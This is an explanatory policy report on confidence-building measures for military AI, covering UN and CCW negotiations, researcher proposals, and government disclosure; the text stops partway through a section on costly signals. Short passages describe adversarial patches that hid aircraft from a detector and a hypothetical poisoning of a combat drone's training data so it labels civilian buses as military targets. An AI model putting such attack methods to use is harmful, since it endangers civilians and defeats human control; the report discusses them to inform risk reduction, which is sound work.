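# Confidence-building measures for military AI: transparency, explainability, reliability and security

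## What are confidence-building measures, and why does military AI need them?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of accidental conflict. For example, two governments may warn each other before a large exercise or keep a direct line open between their defence ministries. States first developed CBMs for troops and ships, and later for biological research, cyberspace and outer space. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer candidate. Armed forces use it to find targets, sort intelligence, advise commanders and steer weapons. The UN Secretary-General's advisers on disarmament are studying how CBMs should adapt, in work that runs through 2026 and 2027. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), which contains their interim findings, lists AI among the fields that existing measures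 do not yet cover well.

The standard definition comes from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). UNODA, in *Military CBMs*, a web page now in its archive, describes them as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and also to "build mutual trust between countries". The office's current page, UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, has a looser wording that takes in any procedure involving national defence organisations, whether one state adopts it alone or many agree on it. The same page holds a long catalogue of examples, and most of them take one of four forms:

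- Information exchange: states share data on budgets, weapons holdings, doctrine or the location of units.
- Notification: a state gives advance notice of exercises, missile tests or flights near a border.
- Contacts: governments set up hotlines, appoint points of contact, exchange officers or invite each other to watch demonstrations of new weapons.
- Limits on activity: states cap the size of exercises or keep heavy weapons out of an area.

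Limits are the hardest confidence-building measures to agree on. Puscas's study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, found that states have promoted them less often in multilateral talks than measures of openness or cooperation. States did accept one in the Vienna Document of 1999, which capped how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a European state could hold in three years.

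Although CBMs are voluntary, Puscas reports that states which abruptly dropped a long-standing practice met stern political reactions, because others had come to expect compliance. Participation in some established measures is nevertheless falling, and the United Nations advisers found that measures tend to lose participants when they are not part of a broader framework. The advisers also distinguished measures that build trust, which often need long political investment, from measures that build confidence, which can work between states that distrust each other. They made this distinction for nuclear weapons, but it also explains the appeal of CBMs for AI, since the leading military powers are rivals.

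### What the software does, and how it differs from other software

Four kinds of military AI come up often. Image-recognition software labels objects, such as trucks or ships, in camera or satellite images. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, such as targets, for a human to decide on. Language models, which produce text in response to written requests, can summarise intelligence reports or help draft plans. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) goes further than the other three because it acts on its own output.

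States have worked out a fairly exact description of that last kind. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts text on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers any weapon that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in to carry out those tasks. The weapon still counts if a person sets the target parameters beforehand. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a later session, the chair said that a weapon remains autonomous if the human names only a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it.

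All four kinds can use machine learning, which causes most of the difficulty. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so if a program miscalculates the range of a shell, an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it. A drone's vehicle classifier, which labels vehicles on the ground as military or civilian, gets its behaviour from data instead. Engineers give it thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until its labels match the ones supplied. An engineer can inspect those numbers but cannot tell from them how the classifier will label the next image.

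The model may therefore have learned something its makers did not intend. In *AI and International Security*, UNIDIR's 2023 survey of AI risks, Puscas describes an uncrewed ground vehicle that often sees trees next to warehouses and comes to rely on that association, although the two are unrelated. Such a shortcut can go unnoticed as long as the surroundings stay the same.

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained or tested on. Suppose a classifier labels 98 per cent of vehicles correctly on clear ground and 70 per cent in snow. If 5 per cent of the test images show snow, it scores 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 97 per cent. On a winter front where 80 per cent of the scenes show snow, it scores 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.70, or about 76 per cent. The software is the same in both places, and the 97 per cent was accurate for the test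 conditions.

Flaws in learned models are also harder to repair. There is often no faulty line of code to fix, so the developer has to retrain the model, and Puscas warns that fixing one weakness may create another or reduce performance elsewhere. Large language models cope better with unfamiliar inputs than the narrow classifiers of a few years ago, as the same survey noted in 2023, but this wider ability creates new safety problems and requires more testing.

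### Four properties of one classifier

People who ask whether they can trust the drone's classifier may mean any of four properties. Transparency is how much the force tells users or outsiders about the system, its rules of use and its record. Explainability is how far a person can learn why the system gave a particular output, such as why it labelled this bus a troop carrier. Reliability is the probability that the system performs as intended under stated conditions, which must be specified because performance can change with them, as the snow example shows. Security is how well the system, its data and its supply chain resist deliberate attack, theft or manipulation.

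A classifier can have one of these properties without the others. It may be reliable, labelling vehicles correctly almost every time, even though nobody can explain how. It may also highlight the wheels and turret on the screen to explain its label and still be wrong about the vehicle. A high score on ordinary images does not establish security either. In one experiment that Puscas describes, researchers placed specially designed patches over military aircraft in aerial photographs, and the patches hid the aircraft from an automatic detector. The researchers did not try printed patches on a real aeroplane, so the result is only suggestive, but a test without an adversary would have missed the weakness.

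Transparency can conflict with security. An attacker who wants to build an image that fools a classifier normally starts with full access to the model, including its parameters and training data, so a force that opened all of this to inspection would make the attack easier. Secrecy is only a partial defence. Puscas cites an attack in which researchers with little or no access to the model made a classifier read a stop sign as a yield sign. A ministry can also disclose a considerable amount without handing over the software. For example, publishing its rules for using the drone gives an attacker far less than publishing the model.

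Diplomats use some of the same words less precisely. The GGE's text of December 2025 called for testing and for people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but it did not mention explainability. By July 2026, one paragraph of the draft report required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Delegates then argued over what these terms required of them. The British delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers use them widely, according to an automatic transcript of the closing session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Australia wanted to add "adequately" before the terms. That seems reasonable, but delegates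 would then have to agree on how much is adequate, which a definition cannot settle.

### Confidence in a system and confidence in a state

"Confidence" can mean confidence in an AI system or in other states. Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, distinguishes "system trust", the belief that an AI tool is reliable, understandable and within legal and ethical limits, from "interstate trust", the expectation that other states will use AI responsibly and predictably. A commander deciding whether to act on the classifier's label needs system trust, while a neighbouring government watching the drone approach its border needs interstate trust.

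A measure can increase a military's confidence in its own AI without reassuring other states, or the reverse. If an air force tests its classifier for a year in secret, its officers gain good grounds for relying on it, but a neighbouring state learns nothing. If the government then publishes a pledge to use AI responsibly, the neighbour may take some comfort, but the classifier is no better at telling buses from troop carriers. The two kinds of confidence can also conflict. A force that has come to rely on its autonomous drones will probably field more of them, which may alarm the neighbour.

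CBMs differ in the same way from risk mitigation measures, which are changes to a system or its use that make harm less likely. The GGE on LAWS text contains many risk mitigation measures, including realistic testing, operator training, work to reduce bias in data, and limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements. A state can do all of this without telling anyone. Sharing its test methods or announcing its limits is a CBM, though the tests and limits themselves are still risk mitigation.

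Legal review shows how the two connect. In a legal review, a state checks that it can lawfully use a new weapon, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the protocol's parties. The review takes place inside a government, where it can stop or restrict an unlawful weapon. The December 2025 text asks states to conduct such reviews for LAWS, and separately encourages them to exchange their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate said this exchange made the paragraph particularly valuable because it lets states build confidence in one another's standards. Ukraine's delegate said that some parties to the protocol have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones. This is a reason to exchange practices, since joining the protocol is poor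 evidence that a state has reviewed a given weapon.

### From a technical fault to an international crisis

UNIDIR's 2023 taxonomy, by Puscas, divides the risks along similar lines, into those of the technology itself and those to global security. The first group comprises safety risks, which are unintended failures such as those under distribution shift; cybersecurity risks, which come from deliberate attack; and risks of human–machine interaction, where people misuse or misjudge a system that may be working as designed. In the second group, miscalculation occurs when a faulty forecast or intelligence summary distorts a decision to use force. Escalation occurs when AI speeds up or widens a conflict, on purpose or by accident. Proliferation covers the spread of AI tools and their use in developing other weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

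The taxonomy does not rank these risks, but illustrates some with real accidents and others with hypothetical scenarios. The scenarios show how a risk in one group can lead to a risk in the other. In one, a surveillance drone uses computer vision to navigate near a contested border. The software misreads the landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone crosses into the neighbour's airspace at a time of high tension. The neighbour sees an incursion and may respond with force. In another, an intruder alters the categories in a combat drone's dataset so that the system classifies civilian buses as military vehicles with high confidence. The operators approve the strike, and when the sabotage is discovered, neither side can be sure who was responsible.

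The chance that a straying drone starts a clash is roughly the chance that it strays multiplied by the chance that the other side treats it as an attack. Better testing lowers the first probability. A prior arrangement for reporting stray aircraft may lower the second without changing the navigation software. Military AI gives states a reason to work on both. Marijan points out that the opacity of learned models affects adversaries as well as users, because a government that sees a machine behave strangely has little way of knowing whether the cause was an error or an order. Speed makes this worse by leaving less time to ask.

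The United Nations advisers have not settled whether CBMs for military AI should address safety risks, security risks or both, or which actors they should bind. They also concluded that transparency alone is no longer enough to ensure accountability.

### Why more confidence is not the aim

Research on automation suggests that confidence-building measures should match people's trust in military AI to what the system can do, rather than simply increase it. Puscas describes this match as calibration. Operators who trust a system too little ignore a tool that would have helped them, while those who trust it too much fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or follow a recommendation that is plainly wrong.

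The standard military example predates modern machine learning. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing, and they lacked suitable training. According to Puscas, operational training had already shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, but nobody corrected the fault or added it to the training protocols. Later investigations did not find the operators negligent. The operators had trusted the system "without question", and more confidence in it would have made matters worse.

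More recent evidence is thinner. Marijan cites press reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target that a decision-support system proposed, often only to confirm that the person was male. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how typical this was. If the reports are accurate, these operators placed great trust in the software. The public has no record of the software's performance, so it cannot judge whether that trust was justified.

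The goal is warranted confidence, which rises and falls with the evidence. Marijan calls a similar idea "assured reliance" and asks that clear claims, evidence and accountability support any decision to rely on a system. The same standard applies between states. A government makes much the same mistake as the Patriot crews if it relaxes its guard because a rival has published reassuring principles, without evidence that the rival's forces follow them.

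## Which measures have been proposed, and which property does each serve?

Most published proposals aim to build either confidence between governments or confidence in the weapons themselves, but not both. Researchers and UNIDIR have mainly proposed steps that governments could take towards one another. The governments negotiating over autonomous weapons have mainly written about how a force should test and control its own weapons, so their text contains very few CBMs.

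### Proposals from researchers

In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (*Orbis*, 2020), Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney made an early case that states could adapt Cold War CBMs to military AI while formal arms control remained difficult.

Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave a fuller list in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that a military that fears falling behind may cut its testing short to field a system sooner, and that rivals who suspect this may do the same. They call the result a "race to the bottom" on safety and note that the pressure is strongest just before and during wars. In the Second World War, for example, Germany moved money from proven technologies into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until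 after the war.

Several of the proposed measures give a state's rivals some reason not to fear losing ground if they test their military AI properly. Senior officials can say publicly that testing matters, a ministry can describe how it tests, and states can agree on common test standards or support civilian research on AI safety. A ministry's description reassures a rival only to the extent that the rival believes it, since the ministry can publish a demanding test procedure and then skip it.

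Other measures address the risk that a machine that has passed its tests will still do something its commander doesn't want. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a human officer can follow broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard an order that no longer makes sense, while an autonomous vehicle follows its programming regardless. Their description of AI is now dated, because language models can interpret loosely worded instructions, though they may still misjudge what a commander wants in a crisis. Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. They also suggested marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are and keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas. They added that nuclear powers could pledge to keep strict human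 control over launch decisions and to put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

They did not expect these steps to solve the problem. Governments that tried to regulate new weapons around 1900 often foresaw the danger but still wrote rules that did not fit the weapons as they developed.

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on foundation models. These are large models, including language models, that developers adapt to many tasks. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues wrote up the proceedings, which contain six measures:

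- Crisis hotlines.
- Incident sharing, in which developers or governments tell one another about failures.
- Model and system cards, which are short documents on a model's intended uses, limits and test results.
- Provenance records and watermarks, which identify AI-made content and so make a forged video of a head of state easier to expose.
- Joint red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis.
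- Sharing of datasets and evaluations.

Companies build most foundation models, so several of these measures depend on companies as well as governments. The workshop also added cards, which are documents that describe individual models and which the earlier work lacked. However, if a military retrains a commercial model on classified data, the public card no longer describes the model its officers use.

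### UNIDIR's ten measures

Puscas drew up a list of ten measures for a workshop with government delegates in May 2024. It covers AI in international security generally, so some items reach beyond the armed forces. For each measure Puscas suggested ways to carry it out:

1. National AI strategies: states that have none commit to writing one, and others share advice.
2. Common definitions and standards for AI safety: technical experts meet to agree on them, perhaps in a new intergovernmental forum.
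3. Legal reviews: a state publishes the outline of its procedure, or pays to train reviewers elsewhere.
4. Talks between militaries: officers meet regularly, for example once a year, to discuss scenarios in which AI could cause escalation.
5. Civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity: states fund it and encourage Track II exchanges, which are unofficial meetings between scientists and scholars.
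6. Measures for particular uses: states declare jointly that they will keep AI out of certain high-risk tasks or set strict limits there.
7. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons: it sets "rules of the road" and ways to avoid unintended escalation.
8. Test practice: states voluntarily publish what they have learned about testing and evaluation.
9. Non-proliferation: states tighten domestic controls and brief other disarmament bodies, for example on AI and biological weapons.
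10. A new UN expert group on CBMs for AI.

A measure's effect depends heavily on how states carry it out. If a state publishes the steps of its legal review, other governments learn something about how it checks its weapons. Paying to train another state's reviewers may improve that state's checks without revealing anything about the sponsor's own.

The easiest measure is publishing a defence AI strategy, which many governments have already done. These strategies signal an intention to limit accidents, but Puscas cautioned that they do not by themselves build trust between adversaries, open a channel of communication between them or settle how they would manage an incident.

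Some delegates at the workshop also worried that measures could be hard to write because AI has no agreed definition. Others pointed out that states developed CBMs for outer space without first defining a space weapon. This precedent is persuasive for talks and notifications, which can start from a description of the particular system. It is less persuasive for a promise not to use AI for a certain task, because a state could dispute whether its software counts as AI.

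### The draft rules for autonomous weapons

The CCW expert group's December 2025 text (GGE on LAWS) lists elements of a possible instrument. Its members drafted it on the understanding that no part was final until the whole was. Most of the practical measures are worded with "should" rather than "must".

The text calls on states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon understand its capabilities, limitations and expected effects, partly through testing and evaluation that includes "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". It sets no pass mark and does not require states to report results. States should also review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. This matters for learned models because retraining can change their behaviour broadly. But the text does not specify whether a routine update to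 a classifier is significant, and the developer may not know until after testing it.

Two of the measures concern training. Commanders and operators should be taught what the weapon can and cannot do, and their training should fit the circumstances in which they expect to use it. States should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and act against automation bias. These measures are directly relevant to failures like those of the Patriot crews.

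The first limit on use prohibits a state from using an autonomous weapon if it cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects in an attack as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires. To limit these effects, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Suppose a commander permits a drone to attack only radar vehicles, inside a square ten kilometres across, for forty minutes and no more than twice. Even if the classifier is badly wrong, it can cause at most two mistaken attacks. With place and time limited, testers know which terrain and season to test for. These limits also keep the drone inside its operating envelope, the conditions for which the force has tested and approved it.

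Under the text, human control must be "context-appropriate", with a responsible chain of command operating the weapon and a person assessing the legal obligations. The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A drone that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the force had tested. States should also ensure that someone can switch the weapon off in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. The text joins these options with "and/or", so a self-destruct timer could satisfy the provision for a drone that has lost its radio link.

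States must also have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. A surveillance drone that strays over a border would probably fall outside this duty because it doesn't attack anyone. Even where the duty applies, the neighbouring state may never see the findings.

The text contains only one measure for openness between states, the voluntary exchange of practice on legal reviews. It has no provision on hacking, tampering with training data or theft of a model, although an attacker could use any of these to defeat the other safeguards.

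### The 2026 dispute over predictability and explainability

The December text dropped words such as "predictability" and "traceability" that earlier drafts had used. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers noticed the omission at an online consultation in January. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, recommended restoring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the July draft did so. The ICRC supported the change and tied it to existing law, saying the requirement would work together with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate.

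At the final session many delegates agreed, and Spain's delegate called the terms cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law. Ukraine's delegate called it "ordinary common sense" that any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable weapon. The doubters asked how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate said that the United Arab Emirates and others kept raising this question. France, Singapore and Japan joined Australia in seeking a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently".

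Engineers generally use "traceable" for the ability to reconstruct a system's development, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Because this overlaps heavily with explainability, the British delegate proposed keeping only "explainable". The text would then focus on making outputs explainable to the people who decide on the system's development and use.

A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested dropping the labels and writing their substance into other paragraphs. The speaker argued that much of it was already there, since a rule about effects that users can anticipate covers predictability. Traceability was the least represented, so the speaker proposed adding that states should keep records, "such as operational logs", sufficient to review how a weapon functioned. This was the most practical suggestion of the debate,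 because an investigator can check whether a log exists even if governments can't agree on whether a weapon is traceable.

Delegates also disagreed about simulation. The July draft had called for testing in "realistic and variable" environments, but the version discussed in September omitted both adjectives. Australia wanted "realistic" restored, and Mexico said tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine's delegate said a simulation should reproduce the actual conditions of use. The British delegate replied that simulations may be unnecessary where a state can establish performance by other means. Stop Killer Robots had already cautioned against basing tests on "realistic simulations".

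The Utrecht speaker warned that without the word "variable", a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of settings that did not match its real use, and suggested "representative and anticipated" instead. The snow example from the previous section supports this wording. Every image in that test set could be realistic, yet the set would still mislead a commander on a winter front because its mix of scenes would not represent the conditions there.

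On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, the draft kept the disputed terms and clarified what they required, although the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms under humanitarian law. It also softened a related duty so that states would ensure that a weapon can be understood, because the chair thought it difficult to guarantee that anyone actually understands it. Switzerland called the draft a possible "landing zone" and warned against diluting it further.

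The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the four terms had been removed. The organisation says that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, and that the final version no longer refers to design and development. That omission is a loss for reliability, because developers choose the training data at that stage. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and had reasons to stress what was missing, but other accounts are consistent with its version. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a later preparatory meeting, records Austria's delegate regretting deletions and last-minute changes by "a few delegations". The chair's summary of the adopted report uses none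 of the four terms, though it mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

Much of the rest seems to have survived. On the last day, Human Rights Watch, in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), welcomed draft provisions that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters and that someone can deactivate it. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate still referred to paragraphs on mission parameters and legal reviews shortly before the adoption. The delegate also stated for the record that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data. In November the review conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

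If Human Rights Watch is right about the wording, explainability is weakened more than reliability. Tests, training and limits on use all support reliability, whether or not the text uses that word. But an officer can meet a general duty to understand a classifier by knowing how often it errs on clear ground and in snow, and may still have no way to learn why it labelled a particular bus a troop carrier.

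### The measures set against the four properties

The table combines overlapping proposals. A filled cell describes how a measure could help, but doesn't prove that it does. A blank cell means the measure has no direct effect on that property. "Own force" means a military's confidence in its own systems, and "other states" means governments' confidence in one another. The measures down to the UN expert group come from the researchers and UNIDIR, and the rest come from the CCW text.

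| Measure | Transparency | Explainability | Reliability | Security | Whose confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies | State principles and intended uses | | | | Other states |
| Talks between militaries | Clarify doctrine and rules of use | | | | Other states |
| Common safety terms and standards | Make states' claims comparable | | Set a shared bar for tests | | Both |
| Published test practice | Shows how a force checks systems | | Spreads better tests | | Both |
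| Published legal-review practice | Shows how a state checks weapons | | | | Other states |
| Civilian safety research | | | Finds causes of failure | Finds attacks and defences | Both |
| Codes of conduct and limits on uses, including nuclear launch | Announce what a state rules out | | | | Other states |
| Incident sharing | Reveals failures | | Helps others avoid the same fault | Warns of new attacks | Both |
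| Crisis hotline | Lets a state report a malfunction | | | | Other states |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Fixes signals for encounters | | | | Other states |
| Marking of autonomous vehicles | Shows how far a machine is in control | | | | Other states |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | | | | | Other states |
| Model and system cards | List uses, limits and test results | | State the tested conditions | | Both |
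| Provenance records and watermarks | Identify AI-made content | | | Help expose forged inputs | Both |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Show how partners would react | | Expose failures | Rehearse attacks | Both |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | Let others repeat a test | | Reveal gaps in testing | | Both |
| Non-proliferation controls | | | | Make theft and diversion harder | Other states |
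| UN expert group on CBMs | Gives states a place to set out their views | | | | Other states |
| Testing and evaluation | | | Find failures before use | | Own force |
| Operator training | Teaches the system's limits | | | | Own force |
| Understandable interfaces | Show what the weapon is doing | Can show why it chose a target | | | Own force |
| Limits on targets, area, time and engagements | | | Keep the weapon in tested conditions | | Own force |
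| Human approval of mission changes | | | Keeps the fielded system close to the tested one | | Own force |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | | | | | Own force |
| Work against bias in data | | | Reduces uneven errors | | Own force |
| Incident investigation | | Can reconstruct a failure, if logs exist | Finds faults to repair | | Own force |
| Explicit duty of predictability and explainability (July 2026 draft) | | Makes outputs clear to decision-makers | Requires predictable functioning | | Own force |

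Of the eighteen measures that researchers and UNIDIR proposed, fifteen serve transparency and none serves explainability. The CCW text supports explainability, but only weakly. An interface may be easy to read without giving reasons, investigations need logs that the text did not require, and the explicit duty of explainability apparently disappeared in September.

This gap is reasonable during an incident but harder to defend afterwards. A neighbouring country whose radar has picked up a stray drone mainly wants to know whether someone ordered the flight. A hotline call can answer that without anyone having to understand the drone's vision software, and a detailed explanation could show a potential enemy how the software works. But if a government later says that its drone malfunctioned and the neighbour suspects a lie, records of what the software detected and how it responded would be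 useful evidence. Incident sharing could grow to include such records, but this is not a central proposal in these lists.

By contrast, five of the measures from researchers and UNIDIR address security, but none of those from the CCW text do. This omission is hard to justify in a text about human control, because an intruder who alters the target data can cause even a careful operator to attack the wrong target. The negotiators may have regarded cybersecurity as a matter for each state.

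Two of the proposed measures, closing an area to autonomous systems and fitting the systems with an off switch, do not make the systems more transparent, explainable, reliable or secure. Both could still prevent a crisis, because closing an area makes encounters rarer and an off switch limits the harm after a failure. A force that judged its safeguards only by the four properties would undervalue these measures.

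### What delegates said they would accept

At the May 2024 workshop, Puscas asked delegates to score options for carrying out the UNIDIR measures. Most measures had two options, for a total of sixteen. Delegates scored each option from 1 to 4 for acceptability (political acceptance and feasibility) and for impact (the positive effect they expected).

Delegates rated a public commitment to write a national AI strategy as the most acceptable option, with an average of 3.7 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Publishing test practice scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. A new UN expert group scored lowest on both measures, with 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact. Puscas suggests that some delegates feared duplicating other talks, and that small delegations would struggle to staff another forum. Delegates expected joint declarations on particular high-risk uses to have the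 greatest impact, at 3.6, but rated their acceptability at only 3.2. Regular talks between militaries about escalation scored well on both measures, with 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact.

Six of the sixteen options scored higher for acceptability than for impact. They cover national strategies, civilian research, testing practices and international briefings on proliferation, all of which a government can support without binding its armed forces. Nine scored higher for impact, and most of these would require a state to discuss its military practice with others, accept limits or join a new body. This fits Puscas's conclusion that states differ mainly over how much they are willing to commit to.

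Delegates' willingness to be open also varied with the subject. Publishing test practice scored 3.5 for acceptability, while publishing the outline of a legal review scored 3.0. Paying to train other states' reviewers was more acceptable than publishing that outline, at 3.3. The code of conduct for autonomous weapons scored 3.0, and Puscas thinks some states may have been reluctant to support it because promoting a voluntary code could weaken their case for a treaty.

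These scores record what a small group of diplomats at one workshop expected, not measured effects, and Puscas describes them as illustrative. Fourteen of the sixteen impact scores lie between 3.1 and 3.6, so the ranking within that range means little. The delegates came from all of the UN's regional groups, so the low score they gave a new expert group is more informative than one from a single bloc would be, but a larger meeting might have ranked the measures differently.

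None of the ten measures covered explaining a system's outputs, so the survey did not test whether delegates would have accepted one that did. Puscas recommended that later talks use table-top exercises with concrete scenarios to identify where states disagree. UNIDIR used a similar method at the CCW group's final session, where it held four workshops on realistic uses of autonomous weapons, according to UNODA's meeting page (2026).

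## What do governments disclose about their military AI, and does disclosure build trust?

Delegates at the UNIDIR workshop found publishing national strategies and test practices among the easiest measures to accept. What is worth disclosing depends on the audience. An operator needs to know when a classifier fails. A member of parliament needs to know that the armed forces use it and under what rules. A neighbouring government mainly wants to know what the system is for, and has the most reason to doubt what it is told.

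### Different meanings of transparency

Governments use "transparency" broadly. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes "internal transparency", what a force's own operators can know about how a system functions, from "external transparency", openness towards outsiders.

The United States has used "transparency" to mean openness within a state and, apparently, openness between states. In 2023 it led a Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary commitments that 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote. Under one measure, states should develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". A state could comply fully with that measure without telling another government anything. In March 2024, however, the American delegation apparently meant openness between states when it praised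 the CCW as a forum for promoting transparency.

Engineers often use "transparency" more narrowly, to mean the ability to look inside a model to test and improve it. A delegate who promises transparent AI may therefore mean a model that engineers can inspect, a manual for officers or a report to other governments. These would reveal very different things to a rival.

### What a force tells its operators and commanders

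Disclosure inside a force consists mostly of documentation. Marijan wants military buyers to require suppliers to document in detail how they developed and tested a system, and its known limitations and biases. UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) also cover whether the training and testing data suit the intended use. They also address the use of proxy data (a stand-in for data the developer could not get) and synthetic data (artificially generated records).

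The level of detail in a disclosure matters. For the drone's classifier in the first section, a data sheet with only the overall score of 97 per cent would mislead a commander on a winter front. Adding the separate score of 70 per cent in snow would show the commander that the drone will mislabel about three in ten vehicles in snowy scenes.

Documentation has weaknesses. Suppliers usually write it, and Marijan warns that developers can manipulate their own certification. It also goes out of date, because an update can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody notices at first. Commercial products like those that forces have used in Ukraine may lack adequate testing for military use, so there may be little relevant to document.

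Commanders don't need to know everything about how a system works. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability". He wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" was doing. An investigator may need more, because after a suspected war crime someone has to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person made the wrong decision. Records that operators never read could settle that question.

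### What a government tells its parliament and public

The most concrete form of public disclosure is an inventory of the AI systems an agency uses and their purposes. In the United States, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 required federal agencies to compile and publish inventories of their AI uses, but it excluded AI in defence and national security systems. The public can therefore learn less about military AI, such as tools that recommend targets, than about civilian uses such as document sorting.

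The exemption makes sense because a complete list would show an enemy which tasks the force has automated. But a ministry could publish the number of systems in each broad category, such as logistics, intelligence and targeting, and show the full list to a parliamentary committee in closed session.

National strategies are more common than military inventories, though perhaps less common than their popularity at the workshop suggests. Puscas described a proliferation of defence AI strategies, but the draft guidelines UNIDIR published the same year found that most national AI strategies left out security and defence or barely mentioned them. Only a handful had a section on the subject, and even fewer were devoted to it. The two accounts may differ because defence ministries also issue their own documents.

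UNIDIR argues that a defence strategy can inform the public of the state's plans, which makes oversight possible, and can also serve as a confidence-building measure by giving other countries a clearer view of the state's aims. Its draft leaves each state to decide whether to publish, and suggests a public version alongside a fuller classified one. This is a sensible compromise for a parliament whose members can read both versions, but a rival sees only the public one and will assume that the most worrying parts are in the classified one.

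A strategy also has to include commitments that readers can check. The draft recommends specific and measurable objectives, with timelines, responsible officials and performance indicators. If a ministry publishes these, members of parliament can ask two years later whether it met them, which is much harder to do with a promise to use AI responsibly. UNIDIR has since published the final text as *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which covers technical, legal and political considerations.

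Israel's case shows how little trust an assurance builds without supporting detail. After journalists reported on the software that its forces used to generate targets in Gaza, Israel argued that AI was not selecting targets without human involvement. According to Marijan, Israel gave little information on how the systems worked, and the assurance did not satisfy people alarmed by the reports. They had no procedure or error rate to check it against.

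### What a government tells other states

A military's AI is hardest for other states to judge. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) gives several reasons. The models are opaque even to their developers, and armed forces keep them secret because they may matter so much in war. Private companies lead the field, which obscures how advanced any one state is. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a system was built for civilian or military purposes. Satellite photographs of a tank, for example, do not show its targeting software.

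Governments could describe how they conduct legal reviews without describing any particular weapon. The outline Puscas suggests publishing could name the departments and experts who take part, while protecting sensitive information. Britain published a description of its weapon reviews in 2016, and Australia submitted one to the CCW expert group in 2018. For AI, the most useful account would include specific details, such as whether the lawyers see test results and whether retraining a classifier triggers a new review. The expert group's December 2025 text left the retraining question open.

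Marijan reports that in 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) proposed that states share more with one another about their standards and procedures for deploying weapons, and about the degree and type of human control in different systems. This would turn some internal transparency into external transparency. It remains unclear whether states would share this much even with their allies.

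### Why a rival might believe a declaration

A government that reads a rival's declaration has to ask whether the rival would have made it even with bad intentions. According to the theory of costly signals, which economists and political scientists developed, a statement is informative when a state with bad intentions would lose a lot by making it.

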